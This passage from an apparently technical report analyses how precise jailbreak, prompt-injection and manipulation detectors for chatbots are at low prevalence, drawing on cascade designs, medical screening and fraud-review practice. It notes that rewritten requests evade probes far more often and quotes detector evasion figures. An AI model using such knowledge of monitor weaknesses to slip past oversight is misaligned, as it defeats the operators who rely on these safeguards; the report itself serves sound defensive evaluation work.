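In that test, GPT-4.1 had a description of the manipulation to look for. The judges in the next table had only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The first two columns of rates are averages over the ten kinds of manipulation, and the precision figures are calculated from them.

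| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 81% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 88% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 94% | 13.9% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4 has a higher F1 than o3 on a balanced test set (0.75 compared with 0.57) because its recall is high, but it flags two-thirds of innocent answers. At 0.1% prevalence, o3's precision is about ten times higher. An operator who chose between them by F1 would therefore get many more false alarms.

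Srivastav and colleagues conclude that detection is fundamentally difficult, and that neither reasoning nor a more capable model closed the gap. But their results don't show the lowest false-positive rate such judges could reach, because each judge answered only yes or no. If the judges gave scores instead, the operator could raise the threshold for flagging, accepting lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms.

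### Choosing the innocent conversations

The innocent conversations in a test are often much easier to classify than those in real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold of a detector called MTK to flag 5% of innocent prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With the chat model Llama-2, the same threshold flagged 23.6% of innocent messages from the Vicuna demo and 20.0% of those from WildChat. With three other chat models, the rate on the Vicuna messages ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. On the imaginary service, a rise from 5% to 23.6% would mean about 236,000 false alarms a day instead of 50,000.

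Changing the set of innocent prompts can even reverse which of two detectors has the lower false-positive rate. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) includes false-positive rates for several versions of Llama Guard, a family of models that classify harmful content. The first version flagged 1.4% of the innocent Vicuna messages, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 5.0%. On the innocent prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are safe, the first version flagged 15.2% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.8%.

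Adding hard negatives to the training data may not solve this. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on data similar to its training set, but flagged about a third of innocent security-related prompts from public collections. Training on extra hard negatives nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had prepared, but many remained on the public prompts. For the three detectors the researchers trained, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts.

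Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so the one-third rate isn't an estimate for ordinary traffic. An operator can combine such a rate with the share of hard negatives in its own log to estimate its overall false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags a third of hard negatives and 0.05% of other innocent conversations, and hard negatives make up 1% of innocent traffic. The imaginary service would then get about 3,330 false alarms from hard negatives and 495 from everything else, for an overall false-positive rate of 0.38%. At 90% recall, precision would be 19%, whereas an operator who tested the detector without hard negatives would expect 64%.

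### How many innocent conversations a test needs

A low false-positive rate is also hard to demonstrate because it takes so much data. The rule of three, which earlier put a limit on missed attempts, works for false alarms too. If the true rate is f, the chance that n independent innocent conversations produce no false alarm is (1 − f)^n, and the limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3

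For small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f, so f ≈ 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this rule first appeared in medical literature in 1975, and drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, its developers must run it on 30,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm. If it raises any false alarms, they need more conversations.

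| Rate to rule out | Sample with no false alarms | With one | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 105,000 |

A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.002%, a fifth of the allowed maximum, would still fail the strictest version of this test 45% of the time by raising at least one false alarm in 30,000 conversations. Developers should therefore plan for a sample well above the minimum.

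Many perfect scores come from samples that are far too small. Abbasi and colleagues tested a word-frequency detector that flagged none of AgentDrift's 825 innocent traces. They report a false-positive rate of at most 0.4%, but a rate of 0.4% would mean a precision of only about 17% at 0.1% prevalence. In a study by Srivastav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 caught every false appeal to popular opinion and raised no false alarms among 200 innocent answers. The upper limit on its false-positive rate is 1.5%, so its precision at 0.1% prevalence could be as low as 6%.

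An operator with its own traffic can avoid labelling 30,000 conversations by running the detector on unlabelled ones and having people read only those it flags. This works because an unflagged conversation can't be a false alarm. In 100,000 conversations from the imaginary service, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate would flag about 90 attempts and ten innocent conversations. Reviewers could read all of these flagged conversations in a day or two. Even before they start, the operator knows that the false-positive rate can be no higher than the flag rate, as with Anthropic's weapons detector.

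The rule of three also assumes that conversations are independent. A crime novelist who discusses poisons with a chatbot every day could single-handedly cause dozens of false alarms, so 30,000 conversations from 1,000 users are less informative than 30,000 that each come from a different user. Sampling at most one conversation per user solves this problem.

### JailbreaksOverTime

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector with 99.7% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 innocent queries from February to December 2023. The innocent queries came from WildChat, but the researchers built most of the attempts by joining jailbreak texts from websites and forums to harmful requests, and 3,000 of the attempts used only 76 different jailbreak texts. People labelled the first month of data, and the detector then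 retrained every week on its own labels.

Those rates give a precision of 99.5% in a dataset with that many attempts. On the imaginary service, the detector would flag 997 attempts and 999 innocent conversations a day, a precision of 50%. At a prevalence of 0.01%, it would flag about 100 attempts and 1,000 innocent conversations, a precision of 9.1%. Both precisions are far better than those of the detector in the running example, which are 8.3% and 0.9% respectively.

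However, 0.1% of 19,650 is about 20 queries, and the 95% interval for a count of 20 runs from about 12 to 31. The true false-positive rate could therefore be from 0.06% to 0.16%, and precision at 0.1% prevalence could be from 39% to 62%. Piet and colleagues give a margin of 0.06 percentage points for recall, but it comes from repeating the training with ten random seeds and doesn't cover this uncertainty. For 90% precision at 0.1% prevalence, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.011%. The dataset is too small to confirm that, because even if the detector raised no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 3 / 19,650, or 0.015%.

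A result such as "recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate" can also depend on who chose the threshold and when. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, the researchers chose the threshold for a 1% rate using the same innocent cases they used for the test. They acknowledge that this "favors the detectors", since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Their test sets with attacks had 585 to 1,533 innocent cases, so only about 6 to 15 of these in each set lay above the threshold.

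The 99.7% recall applies to familiar kinds of attempts. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset, the detector caught only 9% and 12% of the prompts. They had also removed 1,036 role-play prompts that the original source labelled as jailbreaks, because these couldn't be combined with an arbitrary harmful request. A detector on a live service would have to score such prompts, and the operator would have to decide whether to count any flags as false alarms.

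### Attempts labelled as innocent

WildChat is a log of real use, so some of its messages are jailbreak attempts. To find them, Piet and colleagues sent each message to Mistral, another language model, and read the 1,200 messages that got a toxic answer. They found 54 jailbreak attempts, about 0.3% of the WildChat messages.

If the researchers had left those 54 among the innocent queries, the detector would have correctly flagged nearly all of them, but these detections would have counted as false alarms. The false-positive rate would have risen from 0.1% to 0.37%, and the calculated precision at 0.1% prevalence would have been 21% instead of 50%. The researchers could have raised the threshold to bring the rate back to 0.1%, but that would have lowered recall needlessly.

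Some jailbreak attempts probably remain among the WildChat messages labelled innocent, since nobody read the messages that got a harmless answer from Mistral. In another experiment by Piet and colleagues, about 15% of the known attempts failed to get a harmful answer. If the attempts in WildChat failed as often, about ten are mislabelled, and half of the detector's 20 false alarms could be correct flags. The detector's precision at 0.1% prevalence would then be about 67%.

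If an operator assumes its log contains no jailbreak attempts, it will take the flag rate as the false-positive rate. In the running example, the error is small (1.089% instead of 1%). But if the true false-positive rate were 0.01%, the estimate would be 0.1%, ten times too high.

Srivastav and colleagues' results may contain errors of this kind. In the set on false claims of authority, seven of their ten judges each flagged exactly 12 of the 200 answers labeled innocent, and two more each flagged 13. Each label recorded whether the researchers had set up the chatbot to manipulate, and people checked only a tenth of the labels. Several judges may well have flagged the same answers because the chatbot had falsely claimed authority without being set up to.

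Reading every apparent false alarm again takes little time, because there are few. But reviewers who know that the detector flagged a conversation may be inclined to accept the flag, and they would then count every borderline case as a correct detection. To avoid this, the operator can mix in unflagged conversations and not tell reviewers which ones were flagged.

### What a report on a detector should state

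Readers can use recall and the false-positive rate to calculate precision for their own service, but they also need to know how the developers measured both. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at stated prevalences, the false-positive rate for each class of innocent case, and recall for each type of attack. They also recommend choosing the threshold without using the test data. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise ask for recall by type of attack, and for the false-positive rate on traffic like the service's own.

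The next table shows such a report for the detector in the running example, with invented details.

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Unit | Whole conversations |
| Threshold | Chosen in May, before the test |
| Innocent cases | 99,900 conversations from a random sample of June traffic, at most one per user |
| Labelling | Two reviewers read all 1,089 flagged conversations, mixed with unflagged ones, and found 90 attempts |
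| False-positive rate | 999 false alarms, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.94% to 1.06%) |
| False-positive rate by type | 30% of 1,000 conversations about security or violent fiction; 0.7% of the other 98,900 |
| Recall | 90% of 1,000 known attempts from earlier audits: 97% of 800 copied role-play prompts and 62% of 200 translated requests |
| Precision | 8.3% at 0.1% prevalence; 0.9% at 0.01% |

The report should also list any languages or types of attempt missing from the test, so that readers don't apply the overall rates to them.

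## Adding a second test, as medical screening does

The detector in the running example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its actual rate, for 90% of its flags to be right. Doctors who screen for rare diseases seldom have a single test that good either, so they use tests in sequence. Everyone first takes a cheap test that misses few cases. The people it flags then take a more specific test, meaning one with a lower false-positive rate, before anyone is diagnosed.

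As in medical screening, an operator can retest what the first test flags by using a cascade, a series of detectors in which each one after the first examines only what the previous one flagged. How much a cascade helps depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

### Screening for breast cancer

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC) pools results from breast imaging centres in the United States. According to BCSC's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*, radiologists who read digital mammograms between 2007 and 2013 flagged 86.9% of cancers and 11.1% of the screens of women without cancer. An abnormal result therefore multiplied the odds of cancer by about 8, whereas a flag in the running example multiplies the odds of a jailbreak attempt by 90.

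Overall, the radiologists called 11.6% of screens abnormal and found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 screens, so about 4.4% of abnormal results were cancers. The prevalence of cancer was about 0.6%, and at the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, the same test would have a precision of 0.8%. Accuracy also varies with the equipment. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, gives recall from 55% to 91% and false-positive rates from 3% to 16% for different types of mammography.

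Such an imprecise test is still useful because an abnormal mammogram leads only to further imaging, and then to a biopsy if the new images look suspicious. BCSC's *Performance Measures*, which covers 3.7 million screens from 2011 to 2021, defines precision separately for abnormal screens, biopsy recommendations, and biopsies performed. Among radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms, 94.3% had recall in the range experts consider acceptable, but only 57.6% had acceptable precision for abnormal screens.

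Screening programmes also limit how many people they send for further tests. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* found that all eleven breast-screening guidelines it reviewed include the share of mammograms that need further assessment as a performance measure. Medicine calls this the "recall rate", which corresponds to the flag rate in this report. Observational studies support an upper limit, beyond which extra positive results do more harm than good. Seven of the guidelines also include precision, and seven include cancers that appear between screening rounds, which may be cases the screen missed.

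### Two and three tests for HIV

In *A Human Immunodeficiency Virus Screening Algorithm*, two maternity hospitals in the Tokyo area tested 6,461 pregnant women for HIV. The first test flagged 27 of them, and a second test flagged only one of those 27. Laboratory confirmation showed that this woman had HIV and the other 26 didn't, so the second test raised precision from 3.7% to 100%.

The 100% figure depends on a single infected woman. A test that clears 26 out of 26 false alarms could still let up to 11% through in the long run. At that rate, a programme of this size would still flag nearly three uninfected women for each infected one after the second test.

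*Performance of national HIV testing algorithms* provides much larger numbers, including surveys of 82,062 people in Ethiopia, Namibia, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The first test flagged 8,948 people, and the second flagged 7,828 of those. A laboratory test confirmed 7,795 of them, a precision of 99.6%. The second test cleared the other 1,120, who then took a third test as a tie-breaker. It flagged 175, and the laboratory confirmed 105 of those. If everyone cleared by both later tests was uninfected, the second test kept 98.7% of the true flags and 3.1% of the false ones.

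But nearly 10% of the people in those surveys had HIV. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same two tests would have a precision of about 69%, even if the first test missed nobody.

The World Health Organization (WHO) considered prevalence when it decided how many tests an HIV diagnosis needs. *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* describes the WHO's standards. Each test must have a recall of at least 99% and a false-positive rate of at most 2%, and the whole sequence must have a precision of at least 99%. Under the original rule, countries with an adult prevalence of 5% or more needed two consecutive positive results, and other countries needed three.

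In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds by the test's likelihood ratio, which is 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5 for a test that just meets the standard. If the tests' errors are independent, each further positive result multiplies the odds by 49.5 again.

| Prevalence | Precision after one positive test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
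| 1% | 33% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.7% | 71% | 99.2% |

As HIV treatment programmes reach more people, fewer of those who come for testing have an undiagnosed infection. According to *Detection of New HIV Cases Under Epidemic Control*, a case study of Botswana, WHO now recommends three tests whatever the country's HIV rate.

Using three tests in sequence doesn't triple the work, because few people need the later tests. *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* reports that 5,103 of the 204,930 people in a household survey tested positive on the first test, so the other 97.5% needed only one.

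### The running example with a second test

The detector in the running example flags 900 attempts and 9,990 innocent conversations a day. If the operator runs a second test on those 10,890 conversations, and it keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, 810 attempts and 200 innocent conversations remain, a precision of 80%. But overall recall drops from 90% to 81%, because the second test wrongly clears 90 attempts.

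If the second test keeps 20% of the false flags instead, 1,998 innocent conversations remain and precision is only 29%.

| Stage | True flags | False flags | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Second test keeps 2% of false flags | 810 | 200 | 80% | 81% |
| Second test keeps 20% of false flags | 810 | 1,998 | 29% | 81% |

The second test has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 in the better case and 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 in the worse one. After the detector's flag, the odds of an attempt are about 1 to 11. A positive result on the second test raises them to about 4 to 1 in the better case and about 0.4 to 1 in the worse one.

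A cascade can't recover attempts that the first detector missed. The operator can lower the first detector's threshold to miss fewer, but the second test must then remove more false flags. Suppose a lower threshold gives the detector 97% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, so that it flags 970 attempts and 49,950 innocent conversations. A second test that keeps 90% of the flagged attempts and 2% of the flagged innocent conversations leaves 873 attempts and 999 innocent conversations, a precision of 47%. To get back to 80%, the second test would have to keep no more than 0.44% of the false flags.

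The second test can be far slower and more expensive than the first, since it examines so little traffic. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a cascade that processes security logs. In a two-day run, simple detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 signals. The system merged these into 85 alerts for a language model and let another 21 severe signals bypass the model. Analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false, so precision was about 95%.

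The simple detectors took 11 microseconds per event. The language model took 0.9 or 6.1 seconds per alert, depending on which of two models the researchers used, but it ran only on alerts, so it cost less than a dollar a day in total. Running it on every event would have cost thousands of times more. A chatbot service can add human reviewers, who are more expensive still, after the automated stages.

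### When both tests make the same mistakes

Two tests are conditionally independent if a flag from one doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other, among innocent conversations and, separately, among attempts. The operator can then multiply their likelihood ratios. If the tests tend to flag the same innocent conversations, they aren't conditionally independent, and multiplying exaggerates the evidence.

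This can happen even when the second test performs well on ordinary traffic. In the running example's invented test report, the detector flags 30% of innocent conversations about security or violent fiction. The service has about 10,000 of these hard negatives a day, so they produce about 3,000 of the 9,990 daily false flags, although they make up only 1% of innocent conversations.

Suppose the second test flags 60% of hard negatives and 1.4% of other innocent conversations. Among the detector's false flags, it would keep 1,800 of the 3,000 hard negatives and 98 of the other 6,990. That is 19% of the false flags, close to the worse case above, even though the test's false-positive rate on a random sample of innocent traffic would be 2%, which seems to match the better case.

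The relevant number is therefore the second test's false-positive rate on innocent conversations that the first detector flagged. An operator can measure it by running the second test on flagged conversations that reviewers have labelled innocent. Even 100 of these are enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 20%, since the test would flag about two in the first case and about 20 in the second.

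In medicine too, a second test can repeat the first test's false positive. *Self-reported HIV-positive status but subsequent HIV-negative test result* lists causes of false positives, including clerical errors, over-reading of faint test lines and antibodies that react to the wrong target. Such an antibody may affect both tests, because it is still in the patient's blood. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* simulated combinations of tests on 2,780 samples from six African sites. The choice of combinations was often very limited, partly because of "shared falsely reactive results". The precision of the combinations recommended for high-prevalence settings ranged from 75.8% to 100%.

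A third test doesn't necessarily solve this. In the four-country surveys, the first and third tests flagged 80 people in Uganda whom the second cleared, and the laboratory confirmed only 12 of them. In the other three countries, it confirmed 93 of 95 such people. An operator that lets a third detector overrule the second should therefore check the resulting flags separately.

Different detectors for chatbots also have trouble with the same kinds of conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. One was a probe, a small statistical model whose input is the chatbot's activations (the numbers the chatbot computes while processing text). Another was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify each request.

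| Innocent prompts | Probe's false-positive rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |

If 1% of a million innocent prompts were security questions, the probe would wrongly flag about 7,600 prompts. Flash would also flag about 115 of these, even if the two detectors erred independently within each type of prompt. Multiplying their overall false-positive rates gives 33. The number could be higher than 115 if both detectors tend to err on the same security questions.

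The researchers accepted this weakness on purpose. When they set the probe's threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on hard negatives, because they considered it acceptable to flag a security question occasionally.

Their cascade also differs from a medical one. It clears prompts with low probe scores, flags those with very high scores immediately, and sends only those in between to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a slightly lower error rate than either detector alone. A cheaper setting still had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars overlap widely, and the measure of error doesn't correspond to precision at low prevalence. When attempts are rare, immediate flags are risky because an innocent prompt with a very high score never gets a second test.

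### Anthropic's two-stage detector

The weapons detector that Cunningham and colleagues describe is also a cascade. A probe scores every exchange while Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is writing its reply. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that Claude computes anyway. When the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second detector, a version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this task.

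The second detector doesn't decide alone. The system combines the two scores as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second detector's score

Both scores are logits, or logarithms of odds, so zero means even odds and a negative score means an exchange is probably harmless. If the probe score is 2 and the second score is −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. A strongly negative second score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score.

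In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges. If real attempts were only a small part of those exchanges, the second stage kept at most about 0.9% of the probe's false alarms, compared with 2% in the running example. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the work, explains that the probe can be allowed many false alarms because an escalated user gets a refusal only if the second stage agrees.

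Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the two detectors provide different information by comparing how each ranked about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku detector's ranking than the rankings of two language-model detectors did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku detector also stopped more attacks than either did alone, although the researchers chose the weights for the combination on the same data they used to test it.

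This evidence is about missed attacks. Precision depends on whether the detectors share false alarms, and the researchers didn't measure that correlation on innocent traffic. They note that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model detectors did. If the Haiku detector also wrongly flags those requests, a large share of the remaining flags could be chemistry and biology questions from students and researchers.

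Low correlation between the detectors on attacks also has a drawback in a strict cascade, where both must flag an exchange, because the cascade misses any attack that only one of them catches. Using a low threshold for the first detector and a combined score reduces this loss.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The new flag rate and the earlier system's 0.38% measure different things, although Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a detector for chemical weapons on 5,000 random conversations. Switching it on raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged about 1.74% of traffic. An early prototype, tuned to stop as many attacks as possible, refused about 44%.

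Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and recorded its flag rate on real traffic, along with those of three newer versions.

| Version | Flag rate | Extra computing, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate detectors for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 100% |
| One detector that examines prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 27.8% |
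| Probe followed by a language model | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By this measure, the final system flags about a third less traffic than the older design, not 87% less. It flags more than the cascade of two language models, but needs an eighth of the computing and did better against paid attackers. The versions guarded different chatbots, which could explain some of these differences.

### What a low flag rate leaves open

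A flag rate of 0.05% limits false alarms to 500 per million exchanges, which is useful to know if the main concern is how many innocent users get refusals, but it doesn't make any given flag likely to be right.

Suppose a service has ten million exchanges and its detector flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If only 100 exchanges are real attempts, precision can't exceed 100 / 5,000 = 2%, even if the detector catches every one.

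| Real attempts in 10,000,000 exchanges | Highest possible precision of 5,000 flags |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 or more | 100% |

These are upper limits, and in every row the true precision could be close to zero. The limit is prevalence divided by the flag rate, because recall can't exceed 100%. In the running example, the limit is 0.1% / 1.089% = 9.2%, slightly above the actual 8.3%.

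Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries. The two rates would be almost equal if nearly every flag were wrong. Neither the paper nor its appendices report that anyone labelled the flagged traffic, so they don't establish how many flags were false. They also don't estimate how common real attempts were. Reading a random sample of the flagged exchanges would have given a direct estimate of precision.

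### Screening only part of the traffic

Screening a group in which attempts are more common also raises precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends this for defences against impersonation, which could check only high-value decisions such as large money transfers. OpenAI has used a filter of this kind for biological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a fast first model picks out conversations about biology, and only those go to a detector that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges directly instead of selecting a topic.

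Targeting always misses some cases outside the chosen group. *A primary care level algorithm for identifying HIV-infected adolescents* estimates the effect of selecting adolescents for HIV tests by their risk. At a prevalence of 0.1%, clinics would test 377 adolescents for each infection found, compared with 1,000 if they tested everyone. But the algorithm would wrongly rule out one infected adolescent for every 2,189 screened. At that prevalence, about two in 2,189 are infected, so the algorithm would miss between a third and a half of infections, depending on whether the 2,189 includes those selected for testing.

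For jailbreak attempts, the gain in precision can be much smaller than you would expect from the rise in prevalence. Suppose the imaginary service screens only conversations about security or violent fiction, and these include half of the day's 1,000 attempts. The group then contains 500 attempts and about 10,000 innocent conversations, so its prevalence is 4.8%, 48 times the overall rate. If the detector kept its 1% false-positive rate there, it would flag 450 attempts and 100 innocent conversations, for a precision of 82%.

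But the group consists of the hard negatives that the detector flags 30% of the time, so the detector would actually flag about 3,000 innocent conversations, and precision would be 13%. That is only a little better than the 8.3% from screening everything, and overall recall would drop from 90% to 45%. The operator would still save work, because the number of flags would fall from 10,890 to 3,450.

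A topic filter works best when the harm is tied to a particular topic, as with biological weapons. But jailbreak attempts can be about any subject, and users who know about the filter can disguise theirs. An operator therefore still needs to check a random sample of the conversations the filter doesn't select to find out what it misses.

### Where the medical comparison fails

Unlike a virus or a tumour, a user can deliberately evade detection, for example by rewording a request after a refusal. Recall on known attempts may therefore be a poor guide to recall on new ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests missed 8.6% of ordinary requests for help with cyberattacks, but 42.5% of requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed 8.6% of the ordinary requests, and 20.7% of the rewritten ones. A cascade that flagged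 only what both detectors flagged would miss at least 42.5% of the rewritten requests.

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards of up to $35,000 for successful attacks. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours, participants found one serious weakness. This is a more realistic test than a fixed collection of old attempts, but it measures how hard the system is to defeat, not its recall on ordinary traffic.

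Medicine also has better ways to find out whether a flag was right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Diagnostic Digital Mammography* (Sprague, Arao and colleagues, 2017) linked imaging results to state cancer registries, which also record cancers that the imaging missed. No such test can establish what a chatbot user intended, because a novelist and a poisoner can write the same question. There is also no registry that later records the attempts every detector missed.

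The labels for chatbot logs come from human reviewers or another language model. If that model makes the same mistakes as the second test, it will label the test's false alarms as real jailbreak attempts and make precision look too high. Comparing its labels with those of people who haven't seen the detectors' scores can reveal the problem.

Medical screening and log monitoring also differ in consent and in who benefits. A pregnant woman who takes an HIV test may benefit directly from a correct positive result, since treatment can protect her baby. Chatbot users didn't ask for a test, and a correct flag usually brings them no benefit. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that checking whole interactions requires access to transcripts and past conversations, and that operators must weigh prevention against consent and limits on how much data they collect and keep.

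The Tokyo researchers wanted a second test partly because pregnant women suffered unnecessary stress while they waited for confirmation. Chatbot users can avoid that wait, because an automated second test takes seconds. If it clears a conversation, the user never needs to know that the first detector flagged it.

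## Matching the queue to the people who review it

A service can only use as many flagged conversations as its reviewers have time to read. Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes per flag and reads for six hours a day, with the rest of the day spent on breaks, training and discussing difficult cases. That reviewer can get through 120 flags a day.

The next table applies this to the running example. The "good" second test keeps 2% of the detector's false flags, and the one with shared errors keeps 20%.

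| Queue | Flags a day | Reviewers at 3 minutes a flag | Reviewers at 10 minutes | Attempts each reviewer sees a day, at 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10,890 | 91 | 303 | 10 |
| Second test with shared errors | 2,808 | 24 | 78 | 35 |
| Good second test | 1,010 | 9 | 29 | 96 |

The service needs 91 reviewers at work every day, including weekends, because users write to chatbots then too. If each reviewer works five days a week, it needs about 127 in total, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave.

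### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the service uses the second test with shared errors but has 20 reviewers instead of 24. They read 2,400 of the 2,808 flags that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 408 a day and reaches 12,240 after 30 days. If reviewers take the oldest flags first, a new flag then waits about five days. After 90 days, the wait is over two weeks. Hiring four more reviewers stops the growth but reduces the backlog by only 72 flags a day, so the 30-day backlog would take 170 days to clear.

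A team that is just big enough for an average day also falls behind when the number of flags rises. If a new jailbreak prompt spreads and adds 500 flags a day for a week, the 24 reviewers end up with about 3,000 unread flags and need another six weeks to catch up.

Asking reviewers to read faster instead could clear the backlog, but any extra mistakes wouldn't appear in the statistics. Twenty reviewers could get through all 2,808 flags if they spent 2 minutes 34 seconds on each.

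### How card-fraud teams ration alerts

Banks that check card payments are short of reviewers too. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a typical system in which a real-time detector can block a payment. This detector is tuned for precision over recall because blocking genuine payments annoys customers. A slower detector also uses the card's earlier payments and raises alerts after a payment has gone through. Investigators check these alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud. An alert waits between a few minutes and several days for review, depending on its risk, and the paper proposes using any payments made during the wait as further evidence.

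Some teams fix the daily number of alerts instead of the threshold. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) scores every transaction and raises a small, fixed number of alerts, k, each day. The natural measure of such a system is its precision among those k alerts, since nobody reads anything lower on the list. With k fixed, a better ranking raises both precision and recall. On the imaginary chatbot service, nine reviewers can read 1,080 flags a day, so even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 93%, because there are only 1,000 attempts to find.

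A bank can also train its fraud detector on investigators' verdicts. These verdicts arrive quickly but cover only the few payments with the highest scores. For the rest, the bank has to wait until customers report charges they didn't make. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains a method, proposed by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, that learns from both kinds of label. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* describes a system with a separate classifier for each kind and an adjustable weight for combining them. The classifier that learns from investigators' verdicts helps the system keep up when fraudsters change their methods.

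Late labels can also make a good detector look bad. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detector flagged 466 users, of whom only 81 were known fraudsters, an apparent precision of 17%. The researchers looked at 20 of the other 385 and found signs of payment fraud in every case, so they estimated the true precision at 87% or more. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before labels arrive the "blind period" and warns that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

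Cardholders report stolen payments, but customers are unlikely to report a jailbreak attempt that the detector missed, so the blind period never ends for most chatbot conversations.

### Money-laundering alerts

Money laundering is a closer comparison, because it has no direct victim to report it. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which a bank's software raises an alarm and an officer either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities. Banks generally get little feedback on the reports they file.

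The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* has the best figures on what happens to these alerts. The nineteen US banks it covers reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. This estimate is rough because a median isn't an overall rate. It also leaves out any reports that police used without contacting the bank. The institute represents banks, which want lighter reporting duties.

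Banks spend far more than three minutes on an alert. For a later survey, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) divided the yearly working hours of the staff who handle suspicious activity reports by the number of reports filed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* gives the average as 21.41 hours per report, compared with an official estimate of 1.98 hours. The higher figure presumably includes time spent on alerts that staff dismissed. If there were 25 alerts for every report, as in 2017, staff spent an average of about 51 minutes on each alert.

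At that pace, the imaginary service would need over 1,500 reviewers to check the detector's flags. Reading one conversation is less work than tracing money through several accounts, but a reviewer who has to look through a user's history or ask a chemist for advice will also need more than three minutes.

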